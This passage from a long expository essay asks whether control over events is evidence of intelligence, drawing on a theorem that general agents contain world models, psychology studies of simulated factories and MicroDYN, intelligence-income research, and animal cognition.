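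In the proof, we offer the agent something like a series of bets. Suppose a restart button works 70 per cent of the time. We ask the agent to press it 100 times, returning to the same starting state after each press, and let it choose whether to aim for at most r successes or more than r. If r is 20, a perfect agent will choose "more than r". As we raise r, it will keep making that choice until r reaches 70, when it will switch to "at most r". From the switch we can tell that the button works about 70 per cent of the time, even if the agent has no way of telling us. We can repeat this for every action and outcome until we have a full table of probabilities.

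If the true probability of an outcome is P, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the button, with δ = 0.1, the error can be up to about 22 percentage points when n is 11, but only about 7 points when n is 101. So an agent that can handle longer goals must have a more accurate model. Rare events are an exception. If a breakdown has a 1 per cent probability, the permitted error at n = 101 is about 1.5 points, so the agent could treat the breakdown as impossible.

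Richens and colleagues also show that an agent concerned only with the next state doesn't need to know these probabilities. To restart a machine in one try, it needs to know which of two buttons is more likely to work, but not whether the better one works 90 or 30 per cent of the time.

Richens and colleagues use "contain" to mean that someone who knew the agent's whole policy could recover the probabilities from it. They don't show that the agent has a separate map of the world or uses one to plan. Block's lookup machine would contain a model in this sense if its list covered enough goals, and one of Brooks's agents might too. The theorem also doesn't imply that an agent can describe what it knows. Psychologists have tested that separately by asking people about systems they control.

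Richens and colleagues tested a version of their method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments the agent can't fully see, to less general agents, and to agents that choose partly at random, though the model recovered from an agent that randomises is less accurate.

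An observer of a real agent mainly has difficulty verifying the assumption that the agent is competent at all the required goals. A year in a factory tests only a few of them, and the probabilities may change during the year as machines wear out. The observer has to judge from this limited record how the agent would have done with other goals.

### Breadth, novelty and recovery

A broad range of successes is better evidence of a model than one success repeated many times, but a long list of tasks isn't enough. A building with a thermostat, a governor and a hundred doorstops controls many things, but it uses a separate device for each. Breadth is stronger evidence when an agent can combine steps in new orders, because the possible orders soon become too numerous for a prepared list like the one in Block's machine.

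Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with earlier work by Richens and Everitt and find that an agent needs more knowledge to cope with a wide range of changes to its environment than to pursue new goals. Suppose a boiler's pressure and the needle on its gauge always rise together. An agent can plan well in that boiler room without knowing whether the pressure moves the needle or the needle moves the pressure. But if someone bends the needle, the agent has to know which causes which to keep planning well.

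Recovery from a disturbance is weak evidence of learning if the disturbance is familiar. A steam engine's governor corrects for changing loads, and so would a person working the valve by hand, so a steady speed hardly helps us tell which of them is in control. Suppose someone refits the valve so that the movement that used to close it now opens it. As the engine speeds up, the governor's rising balls let in more steam, and the engine goes faster still. A person would probably notice within a minute or two that the valve was working backwards and start turning it the other way. That recovery is much better evidence of learning, provided nobody had told the person about the change or trained them for it.

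A good predictive model isn't enough for intelligence. A tide table predicts high water for a year but can't use those predictions to bring a boat into harbour. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) makes a similar point about consciousness. A thermostat has a model of room temperature in Conant and Ashby's sense, but nobody concludes that it is conscious.

Requiring goals and the ability to act on them would exclude the tide table, but it would not distinguish an agent that learned its model from one whose designers built it in. On Chollet's definition, only the learning would count as intelligence.

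## Does control of a simulated system measure human intelligence?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have asked people to manage computer-simulated systems, such as towns and factories, and scored how well they do. They call this complex problem solving. It is the most direct test of whether control is evidence of intelligence, because everyone manages the same system with the same resources. If Ines and Tom had managed a simulated factory on the same budget, money couldn't have explained a difference in their results.

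### Lohhausen and the Tailorshop

In 1983, the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues described one of the best-known early simulations, in which people acted as mayor of a small town called Lohhausen. Süß and Kretzschmar (2018), in *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance*, list the features such simulations share with real problems. They have many variables that affect one another, so changing one has side effects elsewhere. Some of the information is hidden, the situation changes even if the player does nothing, and the goals are vague and sometimes conflict.

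Dörner thought that intelligence tests, with their short, clearly stated puzzles, missed the ability that such problems require, which he called operative intelligence. *Motivated, Willing, and Able*, a 2022 preprint, describes this ability as including foresight, flexibility and systematic behaviour. Early studies seemed to support him, because they found no correlation between intelligence test scores and success in the simulations.

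Dörner also designed the Tailorshop, a simulated shirt factory. The version that Süß and Kretzschmar report on has 27 variables, ten of which the player sets directly. Wages, for example, affect the workers' motivation, which affects production. The player makes all the decisions for a month, then simulates that month and looks at the results. The score is the factory's total assets after twelve months.

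In 1990, 137 students from Berlin high schools ran two of these factories, which had different starting conditions. Their results in the two correlated at 0.67, so success wasn't mostly luck. Their combined result correlated at 0.34 with their scores for reasoning and 0.22 with their scores for general intelligence.

Süß and Kretzschmar think earlier studies missed this connection because they ran the simulation only once, which gives a less reliable score, and because they often measured general intelligence instead of reasoning. Using a single run would not have been enough to hide the connection, since using one factory instead of two would have lowered the correlation only from 0.22 to about 0.20. But small studies could easily have missed it, because in a study of 40 people, a true correlation of 0.20 fails to reach statistical significance about three times in four.

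### A small system, step by step

A long simulation also has a weakness as a test, because a few bad decisions at the start can spoil everything that follows, and every later score depends on the same system. Wüstenberg, Greiff and Funke (2011), in *Complex problem solving*, compare this to an intelligence test with a single item. They used MicroDYN, a test made of eight to ten small systems that take about five minutes each. The systems have cover stories, such as feeding a cat or training a handball team, but the variables have invented or meaningless names, so knowing about cats or handball doesn't help.

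Each system has up to three inputs, which the player sets with sliders, and up to three outputs. The sixth system in their study had inputs A, B and C and outputs X and Y:

new X = 1.33 × X + 2 × A

new Y = Y + 2 × C

The player doesn't see these equations. X grows by a third every round on its own, and B has no effect. The sliders go from −2 to +2.

In the exploration phase, which lasts about three minutes, the player tries the sliders and draws arrows on a diagram to show what affects what. Suppose she starts each trial from X = 6 and Y = 20.

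| Slider settings | X after one round | Y after one round |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0 | 7.98 | 20 |
| Only A at +1 | 9.98 | 20 |
| Only B at +1 | 7.98 | 20 |
| Only C at +1 | 7.98 | 22 |

Moving one slider at a time lets her separate the effects of A and C. Psychologists call this strategy VOTAT, for "vary one thing at a time". But if she skips the round with every slider at 0, she will see X rise when she moves B and may conclude that B caused it. In the study, 89 per cent of the 222 university students tried each slider on its own in this system, but only 21 per cent drew the correct diagram. In the five systems where outputs changed only in response to the sliders, between 81 and 90 per cent drew the correct diagram.

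In the control phase, the player sees the correct diagram and has four rounds to reach a set of targets. Suppose X and Y are again at 6 and 20, and she has to finish with X between 9 and 11 and Y at 6. C can lower Y by at most 4 per round, so she needs all four rounds, setting C to −2 three times and then to −1. X would grow to nearly 19 if she left it alone. She can let it grow for two rounds, to 10.61, and then set A to −2 for the last two, which brings it to 10.12 and then 9.45.

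If she sets A to +1 in the first round, X reaches 9.98, which is on target. But if she then sets A back to 0, X rises to 13.27 in the second round. It is now growing by about 4.4 per round, and she can take off at most 4, so she can't bring it back to the target. These starting values and targets are invented, but the mistake seems to be common. Only 47 per cent of the students reached their targets in this system, and Wüstenberg and colleagues say that people underestimated the growth.

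In *Double-checks or better no repeated steps* (2026), Ruby, Weise and colleagues recorded how 469 German high-school students explored five systems without any such growth. The students explored more effectively as they moved through the systems. Groups that varied one thing at a time more consistently had higher average scores for both intelligence and problem solving. Wasting steps on repeated tests mattered less consistently.

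### How good is the evidence?

Stadler, Becker and colleagues (2015), in *Complex problem solving and intelligence*, combined 47 studies, with 60 independent samples and 13,740 people, and found an average association of M(g) = 0.433. They call this a correlation, and Süß and Kretzschmar cite it as a correlation with general intelligence, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.49. The notation could be mistaken for Hedges' *g*, the difference between the averages of two groups in standard deviations. A Hedges' *g* of 0.433 would correspond to a correlation of only about 0.21.

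If someone is two standard deviations above average in control, the best prediction is that her intelligence is 2 × 0.433, or about 0.87, standard deviations above average, which is an IQ of about 113. The typical error of this prediction is √(1 − 0.433²), or 0.90, standard deviations. If both scores follow a bell curve, 95 per cent of people who control as well as she does have IQs between about 87 and 140, and one in six has a below-average IQ.

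If two people are picked at random, the one who controls the system better will be the more intelligent about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Successful control of a simulation is therefore evidence of intelligence, but a poor way to measure one person's intelligence.

The correlation was 0.58 for tests made of many small systems and 0.34 for realistic simulations. The same person's predicted intelligence would be 1.16 standard deviations above average in the first case and 0.68 in the second. Süß and Kretzschmar give two reasons for the difference. A score from many small systems is more reliable, and people can also draw on what they already know in a realistic simulation. In the Tailorshop, for example, knowledge of economics correlated with success at 0.36, slightly more than reasoning did.

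It isn't clear how much of the difference comes from prior knowledge. Süß and Kretzschmar also report on 152 university students from a study using a forestry simulation called FSYS. It has 85 variables, but its trees and pests have invented names, so real knowledge of forestry is of little use and had no significant correlation with success. Yet success correlated with reasoning at 0.34, exactly as in the Tailorshop. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different students and different versions of the intelligence test, but it gives no sign that removing prior knowledge makes control a better indicator of reasoning.

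### Does understanding a system improve control?

The best single predictor of success in the Tailorshop was how much the students knew about that particular factory before they ran it. After an introduction, they answered questions such as whether raising one variable would raise another, and their scores correlated at 0.51 with later success. Students who reasoned better also tended to know more about the factory.

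Süß and Kretzschmar conclude that reasoning helped mainly through knowledge of the factory and had no direct effect, which is a little too strong. They estimated the direct effect at 0.12. This was not statistically significant, but a study of 137 students can't show that an effect of that size is zero. The effect through knowledge was only slightly larger, at about 0.17 when calculated from their correlations.

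Wüstenberg and colleagues found the same pattern in MicroDYN. Students with better reasoning controlled the systems better, but once the researchers took into account how well students had worked out the diagrams, the direct effect of reasoning was no longer significant. This is surprising, because everyone saw the correct diagram during the control phase. The researchers explain that studying the correct diagram does not help students as much as having worked out the system themselves.

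These results are correlations, so they don't show what would happen if we taught people how a system works. In *Determinants of the Control of Dynamic Systems*, Goode (2011) tested this by giving people complete, partial or no information about a system's structure. Across her studies, knowing the structure improved people's control, and people without this knowledge did no better than randomly generated moves. Fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, helped people acquire the knowledge and use it.

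Goode also found that making a system only slightly more complex could lower scores to the lowest level. If a system is so hard that nearly everyone fails, the results can't distinguish the more intelligent people from the rest, so a near-zero correlation with intelligence may show only that the task was too difficult.

Her experiments show that knowledge of a system improves control of it, which supports one part of the claim that intelligence causes control. Only correlations support the other part, that intelligence leads people to acquire this knowledge, because experimenters cannot randomly assign people to be more or less intelligent.

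However, Goode cites a 1984 paper by Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent as one of several that seem to show people learning to control a system without knowing its structure. In some later studies, explaining the structure to people made no significant difference to how well they controlled it.

One explanation is that people remember which actions worked. A player may learn to push the slider up two notches when the output is low, without knowing why. She is then using a small version of the list in Block's machine. Another explanation is that she understands the system but can't put her understanding into words, as many people can ride a bicycle but can't explain how they balance. A questionnaire would miss this knowledge. Süß and Kretzschmar found no such gap between what people could explain and how well they performed in the Tailorshop, and they suggest that a realistic factory encourages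 people to form explicit theories about it.

These results may be compatible if remembering actions is enough to control some systems but not others. Goode found that knowledge was necessary to control the systems she used, but controlling a simpler system might require less.

Changing the goal helps separate memory from understanding. In an experiment that Süß and Kretzschmar describe, some people explored a system while pursuing a particular goal, and others explored it freely. Both groups later did equally well at that goal. When the researchers set a new goal, the people who had explored freely did better, presumably because they had learned how the system worked and not just which actions led to one result. This fits the theorems that connect success at many goals with a predictive model. A test with only one goal may therefore give the same score to people who understand the system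 and people who have only memorised what to do.

### A separate ability or another measure of reasoning?

Even in the tests with small systems, reasoning scores leave much of the variation in performance unexplained. In the study by Wüstenberg and colleagues, reasoning scores explained 39 per cent of the variation in how well people worked out the systems and 31 per cent of the variation in how well they controlled them. Reasoning scores alone explained 12 per cent of the variation in school grades, and adding the MicroDYN scores raised this to 18 per cent. The researchers conclude that complex problem solving is partly separate from reasoning. An ordinary reasoning puzzle presents all the information at once, but in MicroDYN people have to find the information themselves and respond to feedback.

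Süß and Kretzschmar object that the comparison depends on how broadly researchers measure intelligence. Suppose a general intelligence score is the average of four uncorrelated abilities, and success in a simulation correlates at 0.4 with one of them and at zero with the others. Success will then correlate at only 0.4/√4 = 0.2 with the general score. The abilities that intelligence tests measure correlate with one another, so the real drop is smaller, but the correlations in the two studies show a similar effect.

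| Part of the intelligence test | Correlation with success in the Tailorshop | Correlation with success in FSYS |
|---|---|---|
| General intelligence | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| All reasoning tasks | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Numerical reasoning | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Verbal reasoning | Not reported | 0.02 |

The FSYS study used a shorter intelligence test with only reasoning and speed tasks, which may be why its general score did nearly as well as reasoning alone. The correlation also depends on what the control score includes. *Working Memory, Fluid Reasoning, and Complex Problem Solving* reports a correlation of 0.33 between reasoning and control alone from the same forestry data, and 0.42 when the score also includes what people learned about the forest.

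Measuring reasoning too narrowly can also create the appearance of a separate ability. Wüstenberg and colleagues used a single reasoning test, an advanced version of Raven's Progressive Matrices. Suppose that grades, Raven scores and MicroDYN scores have only reasoning in common, and that reasoning correlates at 0.5 with grades, 0.8 with Raven scores and 0.7 with MicroDYN scores. Raven scores would then explain 16 per cent of the variation in grades, and both tests together would explain about 18 per cent. MicroDYN would improve the prediction without measuring a new ability, because the two tests together measure reasoning better than Raven's alone. The improvement in the actual study was six percentage points, so this effect could account for part of it but perhaps not all.

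Motivation and personality may also explain some of the differences in performance. In *Motivated, Willing, and Able*, which had not been peer reviewed when it appeared, 152 adults did 61 trials of a deliberately confusing simulation. Conscientious and extraverted people coped better when its behaviour became partly random. People who enjoy thinking hard coped better when their actions took effect only after a delay. Both results held after the researchers allowed for general mental ability. If these results are right, persistence and curiosity are part of what a simulation measures and a short puzzle misses.

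To establish that simulations measure a new ability, researchers would also need to show that people who do well in one simulation do well in others. In research that Süß and Kretzschmar summarise, university students ran a simulated power plant, a simulated high-technology company and the Tailorshop. Their results in the three simulations correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38. A reasoning test therefore predicts success in the Tailorshop about as well as success in another simulation does. The students' intelligence test scores also explained almost all of what their results in the three simulations had in common.

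This is a strong argument against a separate ability behind success in realistic simulations. It is less decisive for MicroDYN, where scores on the small systems correlate strongly with one another. But the systems are very alike, and people who have learned to vary one thing at a time can use that method on all of them. Herrmann, Beckmann and Kretzschmar (2023), in *The role of learning in complex problem solving using MicroDYN*, still considered it an open question which traits explain performance on complex problems.

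### Are small systems complex enough?

Süß and Kretzschmar think that tests like MicroDYN have gained reliability by leaving out most of what made complex problems complex. A player with three sliders can test each one separately in three rounds and use a fourth to see what happens when she does nothing. In the Tailorshop, testing each of the ten settings separately would take ten of the twelve months, and the factory could lose money the whole time. There are also 45 pairs of settings that might affect each other. Some effects are delayed, so even a careful test may show nothing that month. The player has to start with good guesses, which come largely from what she already knows about business.

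A high MicroDYN score may therefore show that someone can do a simple experiment and use its results. This skill is valuable and requires reasoning, but it isn't obviously the skill needed to run a town or factory. Süß and Kretzschmar call the restriction to small systems a "cul-de-sac" and recommend realistic simulations that psychologists develop with experts in the field.

Scores on realistic simulations are hard to interpret as measures of intelligence because they can also depend on a player's knowledge and goals. A player may do well in the Tailorshop because they know some economics, or badly because they have unusual goals and the score counts only total assets. Even the Tailorshop leaves out conversation, although Süß and Kretzschmar point out that real executives spend more than 80 per cent of their time talking to people.

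Simplifying a test removes some causes of success other than intelligence, which makes control better evidence of intelligence but less like what people do outside the laboratory. *Development and Validation of a Game-Based Assessment for Complex Problem Solving* proposes games as a compromise, since a game can be open-ended and still record every move.

### Similar tasks for language models

Researchers have started to give language models related tasks, though apparently not the Tailorshop or MicroDYN. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) presents 25 interactive psychological tasks that people and language models can do using the same permitted actions. The tasks include tests of memory, social decisions, risky choices and learning from rewards.

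Other work is closer to engineering. In *Benchmarking and Reasoning Distillation of Large Language Models for Feedback Controller Design* (2026), six language models designed controllers for 132 system configurations. The GPT and Qwen models differed mainly in how well they applied knowledge of controller design, such as how strongly a controller should react to an error. This knowledge resembles the students' knowledge of economics in the Tailorshop more than it resembles their reasoning. In *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (2026), the language model is itself the controller, as a person is in the Tailorshop.

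The name of the field can cause confusion. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the psychologists' term to any problem that a model has to solve through intermediate steps under constraints. A long proof could count, although the problem doesn't change while the model works on it.

If a language model took MicroDYN, we couldn't use the correlation of 0.58 to estimate its intelligence, because that figure describes differences between people. As with chess, a high score would also be weaker evidence of intelligence in a program than in a person. A short program that tried each slider in turn, worked out the equations and calculated the best settings would probably outscore most of the students.

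## Does intelligence give people more power over events?

The players of a simulation all run the same factory, but people outside the laboratory start with different families, money and connections, which makes a link between intelligence and success harder to interpret. Nobody has a direct measure of a person's power over events, so researchers use indicators such as performance at work, income and the prestige of a job. These are only rough guides. For example, a surgeon may earn three times as much as a mayor but lack the mayor's power to close a street to traffic.

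### Performance at work

In 1998, the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. Their summary has more than 6,500 citations, according to Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argued that psychologists had greatly overestimated how well most hiring methods work, and re-estimated the correlation for ability tests at 0.31.

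Both figures include corrections, and the dispute is mainly about one of them. Most of this research compares test scores with supervisors' ratings, which are unreliable and so lower the correlation. Employees also tend to be more alike than the people who applied for their jobs. If a firm hires only high scorers, its staff will all have similar scores, and the scores will hardly predict who does best. Psychologists call this range restriction, and the usual correction for it is

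corrected correlation = Ur / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among employees, and U is the spread of applicants' scores divided by the spread of employees' scores. Suppose test scores and ratings correlate at 0.28 in a firm, and the ratings have a reliability of 0.6. The first correction gives 0.28/√0.6, or 0.36. The second correction raises this to 0.50 if employees' scores are 0.67 times as spread out as applicants', the ratio Hunter used in 1983, but only to 0.40 if the ratio is 0.9.

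Sackett and colleagues think a ratio near 0.9 is usually more realistic. If employers hired the top half of applicants by test score, the spread of scores among those hired would be 0.6 times the spread among all applicants. But about 80 per cent of the studies test people who already have the job, and most of them were hired in some other way, such as by interview. Even if interview results correlate at 0.5 with test scores, hiring the top half by interview gives a ratio of about 0.92. Sackett and colleagues made no correction for range restriction when they had no sound basis for estimating the ratio.

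Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, defend the older correction. It came from studies of a test that American employment offices gave to unemployed people, who probably resembled the whole workforce. They also cite earlier research in which the raw correlation was 0.23 in studies of applicants and 0.21 in studies of current staff, which suggests that range restriction was similar in both. This evidence is weak because other differences between the studies could have offset a difference in range restriction. Sackett and colleagues, replying to other critics in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, say they support the correction when researchers have the information needed to make it.

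The two sides are partly answering different questions. An employer wants to know how well a test predicts performance among applicants. To find out whether intelligence gives people more control, we need to compare people across the whole population, including those who would never apply. This wider comparison could justify a larger correction, but nobody knows how much larger.

More recent studies show a lower correlation. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (Sackett, Demeke and colleagues, 2023) combined 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people in total. The average correlation was 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after it.

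A stronger objection, from Cucina and Hayes, is that supervisors' ratings are a poor measure of performance. They reanalysed some of Hunter's data, correcting for unreliability but not range restriction. General mental ability correlated at 0.27 with ratings but 0.49 with hands-on tests, in which people carry out tasks from the job. In the US Army's Project A, it correlated at only 0.15 with a measure based on ratings and 0.65 with general soldiering proficiency. The 0.65 figure is less impressive than it looks, because the proficiency score included written tests of job knowledge, and people who do well on one written test tend to do well on another.

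The table shows what these correlations mean for two workers picked at random, assuming that scores and performance follow a bell curve.

| Estimate | Correlation | How often the higher scorer performs better |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, 1998 summary | 0.51 | 67% |
| Ratings, revised estimate | 0.31 | 60% |
| Ratings, studies from this century | 0.22 | 57% |
| Hands-on tests, Hunter's data | 0.49 | 66% |
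| Ratings, Hunter's data | 0.27 | 59% |

Sackett and colleagues object that hands-on tests measure people's best performance rather than their usual performance. A driver who passes a test may still regularly check his phone at the wheel. Intelligence also doesn't always predict objective measures of performance. Vinchur and colleagues found in 1998 that salespeople's general ability correlated at 0.40 with their managers' ratings but only 0.04 with their sales.

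Hands-on tests resemble the simulations in that everyone has the same task and equipment, and both correlate about equally with intelligence. A salesperson's results, by contrast, also depend on the district and the product. Intelligence may therefore matter more to what people can do with given means than to what they achieve in an ordinary year, although the difference between the correlations could also come from how researchers measured performance.

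### Income and wealth

*Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2007) combined studies that followed people over time and found that intelligence was a powerful predictor of education, occupation and income, but not overwhelmingly better than parents' social position or school grades. The link with education is particularly strong, with a correlation of 0.56 between intelligence and how far people go in education, based on 84,828 people (Strenze, 2015).

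The link with income is weaker. *Do you have to be smart to be rich?* (Zagorsky, 2007) used a survey that has tracked a large group of Americans since their youth. Their test scores correlated at 0.30 with their later incomes, according to Macmillan's *Smart and rich?*, a textbook chart of Zagorsky's data for 7,403 people. After holding several other factors constant, Zagorsky found that each extra IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year, or about $3,500 to $9,200 for a 15-point difference.

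Zagorsky found no statistically distinguishable relationship between IQ and wealth. Wealth gives people power over events by letting them buy a company, pay for a campaign or wait for a better offer. His result doesn't rule out an effect of intelligence on wealth. If a researcher holds income constant, for example, the comparison leaves out any wealth that people gained because intelligence raised their income.

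### Are the top earners the most intelligent?

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, it levelled off at one standard deviation above the average, an IQ of about 115. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in wages.

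The pattern for prestige was similar but weaker. Linköping University (2023) reports that differences in prestige among accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to cognitive ability. This comparison doesn't show whether intelligence helps someone get into parliament, because it includes only people already in these professions.

The levelling off may be specific to Sweden or to the Swedish data. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) found the opposite in Finnish military records. In both countries, average ability was nearly flat across the lower 40 per cent of earners and then rose, but in Finland it rose even faster near the top. Finnish men in the top 1 per cent of earners were on average at the 80th percentile of ability, 12 percentiles above men at the 90th percentile of earnings.

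In *Steeper at the Top*, Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö (2024) confirmed the Finnish result and found almost the same pattern in Norway, using records of more than 350,000 men in each country. Terviö couldn't explain why Sweden was different, but he suggested that the countries might separate earnings from investment income differently, or that some future top earners in Sweden hadn't tried hard on the test.

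The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since neither found that top earners are mostly geniuses. In Finland and Norway, the top 1 per cent of earners scored on average one standard deviation above men with median earnings. In the simple bell-curve model of control, a gap of that size would imply a correlation of about 0.37.

Almost no top earners in Finland and Norway had the lowest scores for cognitive ability, but some men with high scores earned very little. A certain level of intelligence may therefore be almost necessary for the best-paid work, but not enough to get it. The Finnish army also gave its conscripts 218 yes-or-no questions about traits such as self-confidence and leadership motivation. These scores rose with earnings in much the same way as the cognitive scores, although the two correlated at only 0.41.

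### What else could explain the link?

Family background is an obvious confounder, since a child of rich parents may get a tutor at ten and a job with her uncle at twenty-two. Researchers can allow for this by comparing people from similar backgrounds. Suppose test scores correlate at 0.30 with income, and parents' social position correlates at 0.30 with both. The formula that removed the effect of age from Spearman's data then gives a remaining link of

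(0.30 − 0.30 × 0.30) / (1 − 0.30²) ≈ 0.23

In this invented case, background explains about a quarter of the link. But the calculation removes only the advantages that researchers have measured, so adjusting for parents' income doesn't remove any advantage that came from the uncle.

Adjusting for a person's own education is riskier. If intelligence helps people get degrees, and degrees help them get good jobs, comparing only people with the same degree removes part of the effect we are trying to measure.

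Advantages such as money for more schooling can also raise test scores. The Finnish men's earnings can't have raised their scores, because they took the test years before Terviö measured their earnings at ages 35 to 45. But a privileged childhood could have raised both their scores and their earnings, and Terviö notes that the order of events doesn't rule out such hidden causes.

Comparing brothers or sisters accounts for more of the family's influence, including parts that nobody has measured. Suppose men who score 15 points higher than unrelated men earn £5,000 a year more on average, while men who score 15 points higher than their own brothers earn £4,000 more. The £1,000 difference would probably come from something brothers share, such as their parents' money or neighbourhood. The same method could test whether politicians owe their seats to their families. If elected politicians usually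 scored higher than their own brothers, a famous surname couldn't explain the difference.

Sibling comparisons can still mislead. One brother may have been seriously ill as a child, which could lower both his score and his income. They can also make the effect of intelligence look too small, because errors in the test matter more when the people are alike. If a test has a reliability of 0.9 and brothers' scores correlate at 0.5, the reliability of the difference between brothers is only

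(0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8

An ordinary comparison would therefore show about 90 per cent of the true effect, and a comparison of brothers about 80 per cent, even if the family had no influence on the result.

Studies of people in elite posts can make intelligence seem hardly to matter, even when it was an important reason why many of them got there. In the bell-curve model, again with a correlation of 0.5 between intelligence and power, if the most powerful 1 per cent become chief executives, the correlation among them falls to about 0.18. Intelligence and the other causes of power also become strongly negatively correlated among chief executives, at about −0.78, because someone with few connections needed a great deal of intelligence to get the job.

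This doesn't explain the Swedish result, though, because in the same model average intelligence keeps rising with power all the way to the top. A University of Amsterdam (2023) report on the study suggests that luck and the social environment a person was born into probably play a major part among the highest earners. Those explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't measure luck.

### Does intelligence matter more for groups?

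The economist Garett Jones argues that intelligence matters more for the success of groups, especially nations, than for the success of individuals. If people benefit from the intelligence of those around them, comparisons between individuals in one country will miss much of its effect.

Suppose each extra IQ point adds £100 a year to a person's own income, and each extra point in the national average adds £400 to everyone's. Two people in the same country who differ by ten points will then differ by £1,000 in income, while two countries whose averages differ by ten points will differ by £5,000 in average income.

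Intelligence could give people more power over events by helping them cooperate. Suppose Ines buys parts every week from a supplier. If both are honest, each gains £3,000. If one cheats, the cheat gains £5,000, the other gets nothing, and they never trade again. If there is always an 80 per cent chance of another deal the following week, each can expect to gain £3,000/(1 − 0.8), or £15,000, in total if both stay honest. Cheating brings only £5,000, plus whatever the cheat can earn elsewhere. People who think ahead are more likely to see this, and their honesty benefits the people they trade with. But intelligence can also make someone a better swindler, so it could either increase or reduce cooperation.

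Intelligence can also give people power over events by helping them invent things. Terviö cites research by Aghion and colleagues in which about 7 per cent of Finnish men with the highest score on a test of visual patterns were inventors, compared with less than 1 per cent of those who scored below the median. Other people get much of the benefit from an invention, as they did from Trevithick's steam engine, so an inventor's income can understate what his intelligence contributed.

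These mechanisms are plausible, but the evidence from countries is much weaker than the evidence from individuals. Critics of national IQ figures object that many come from small or unrepresentative samples, and that researchers tested people in different years with different tests. Children who have never taken a multiple-choice test may also do badly for reasons that have little to do with intelligence.

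Even accurate national averages wouldn't show whether intelligence makes countries richer. Wealth could instead raise test scores, since rich countries can pay for better schools, food and health care. The Flynn effect shows how much a country's average can change in a short time. Good government could also raise both income and scores. North and South Korea had the same language and much the same history until 1945, and the large difference in their incomes since then is hard to explain by any earlier difference in intelligence.

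There are also fewer than 200 countries, and neighbours often share a history, a climate and trading partners, so they aren't fully independent cases. A strong correlation across countries would fit Jones's argument, but it would fit several others about equally well.

### How large a cause is it?

Intelligence is probably a moderate cause of success. If the American correlation of 0.30 between intelligence and income were entirely causal, a gain of 15 IQ points would move a person with a median income to about the 62nd percentile. If family background explained a quarter of the correlation, as in the invented example, the person would reach about the 59th. Either gain would be worthwhile but would leave the person far below the top earners.

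Intelligence seems to have a larger effect when people do a demanding task with the same equipment, and a smaller one when success depends on property or position. Other traits also matter at work. In the revised estimates from Sackett and colleagues, structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, had a correlation of 0.42 with job performance, compared with 0.31 for ability tests and only 0.07 for years of experience.

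Authority gives people power that intelligence alone can't, and it can also increase the effects of intelligence. If better thinking saves 1 per cent of costs, a shopkeeper who spends £100,000 a year saves £1,000, while the head of a company that spends £1 billion saves £10 million. So even if intelligence explains little about who becomes head of a company, it could still make a large difference to what the company does.

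## What does behaviour show about intelligence in animals and simpler organisms?

Animals can't take a vocabulary test, so researchers infer their intelligence from what they do. A psychologist may tie food to the far end of a string and see whether a bird pulls it in. Biologists also count innovations, such as new ways of getting food seen in the wild. *Waterbird solves the string-pull test* describes gulls that have learned to feed on rubbish and at fisheries and mink farms. It also cites earlier work across 17 orders of birds, which found more feeding innovations in species with larger forebrains for their size. Researchers can also study how a species copes in a place where it has never lived.

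All of these methods look for responses to something new. Spiders build intricate webs, but they have done so for over a hundred million years, so natural selection could have shaped every step. Mink farms are too recent for gulls to have evolved a specific response to them, although gulls may have evolved to try almost any food they come across.

### Do animals have a general factor?

To look for a general factor in mice, researchers give the same animals several tests with little in common, such as finding a platform hidden under water and telling smells apart. A strong swimmer has no advantage in the smell test. According to *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, a single factor in such studies typically accounts for around 40 per cent of the variation in performance. In people the figure is about half, as Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) note in *Evidence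 for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*. Researchers have reported a general factor in mice, dogs, primates and some birds.

In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2016) found this evidence consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but said researchers still need to validate the factor before calling it intelligence, especially in primates. Some of the 28 commentaries on their review were more sceptical. One argued that a table of entirely positive correlations is not evidence of domain-general intelligence. The rival explanations of the human general factor imply the same.

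Forty per cent is also less impressive than it sounds. If k tests all correlate with one another at r, the first principal component, the weighted total that captures the most variation, accounts for

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

With five tests, a share of 40 per cent requires an average correlation of only 0.25. Five unrelated tests would give 20 per cent in a very large sample, but in a sample of 20 animals, chance correlations would typically raise that to about a third. Samples this small are common. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* describes three earlier studies, typically of fewer than 20 animals, in which 6, 8 and 12 of the 15 correlations between tests were below 0.25.

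Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues combined the results of many studies in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (2020) and found an average correlation of 0.18 between animals' scores on different tests. The average correlation in Spearman's table of school marks is 0.61. With a correlation of 0.18, an animal that beats another on one test will beat it on a second about 56 per cent of the time, which is weak support for general intelligence.

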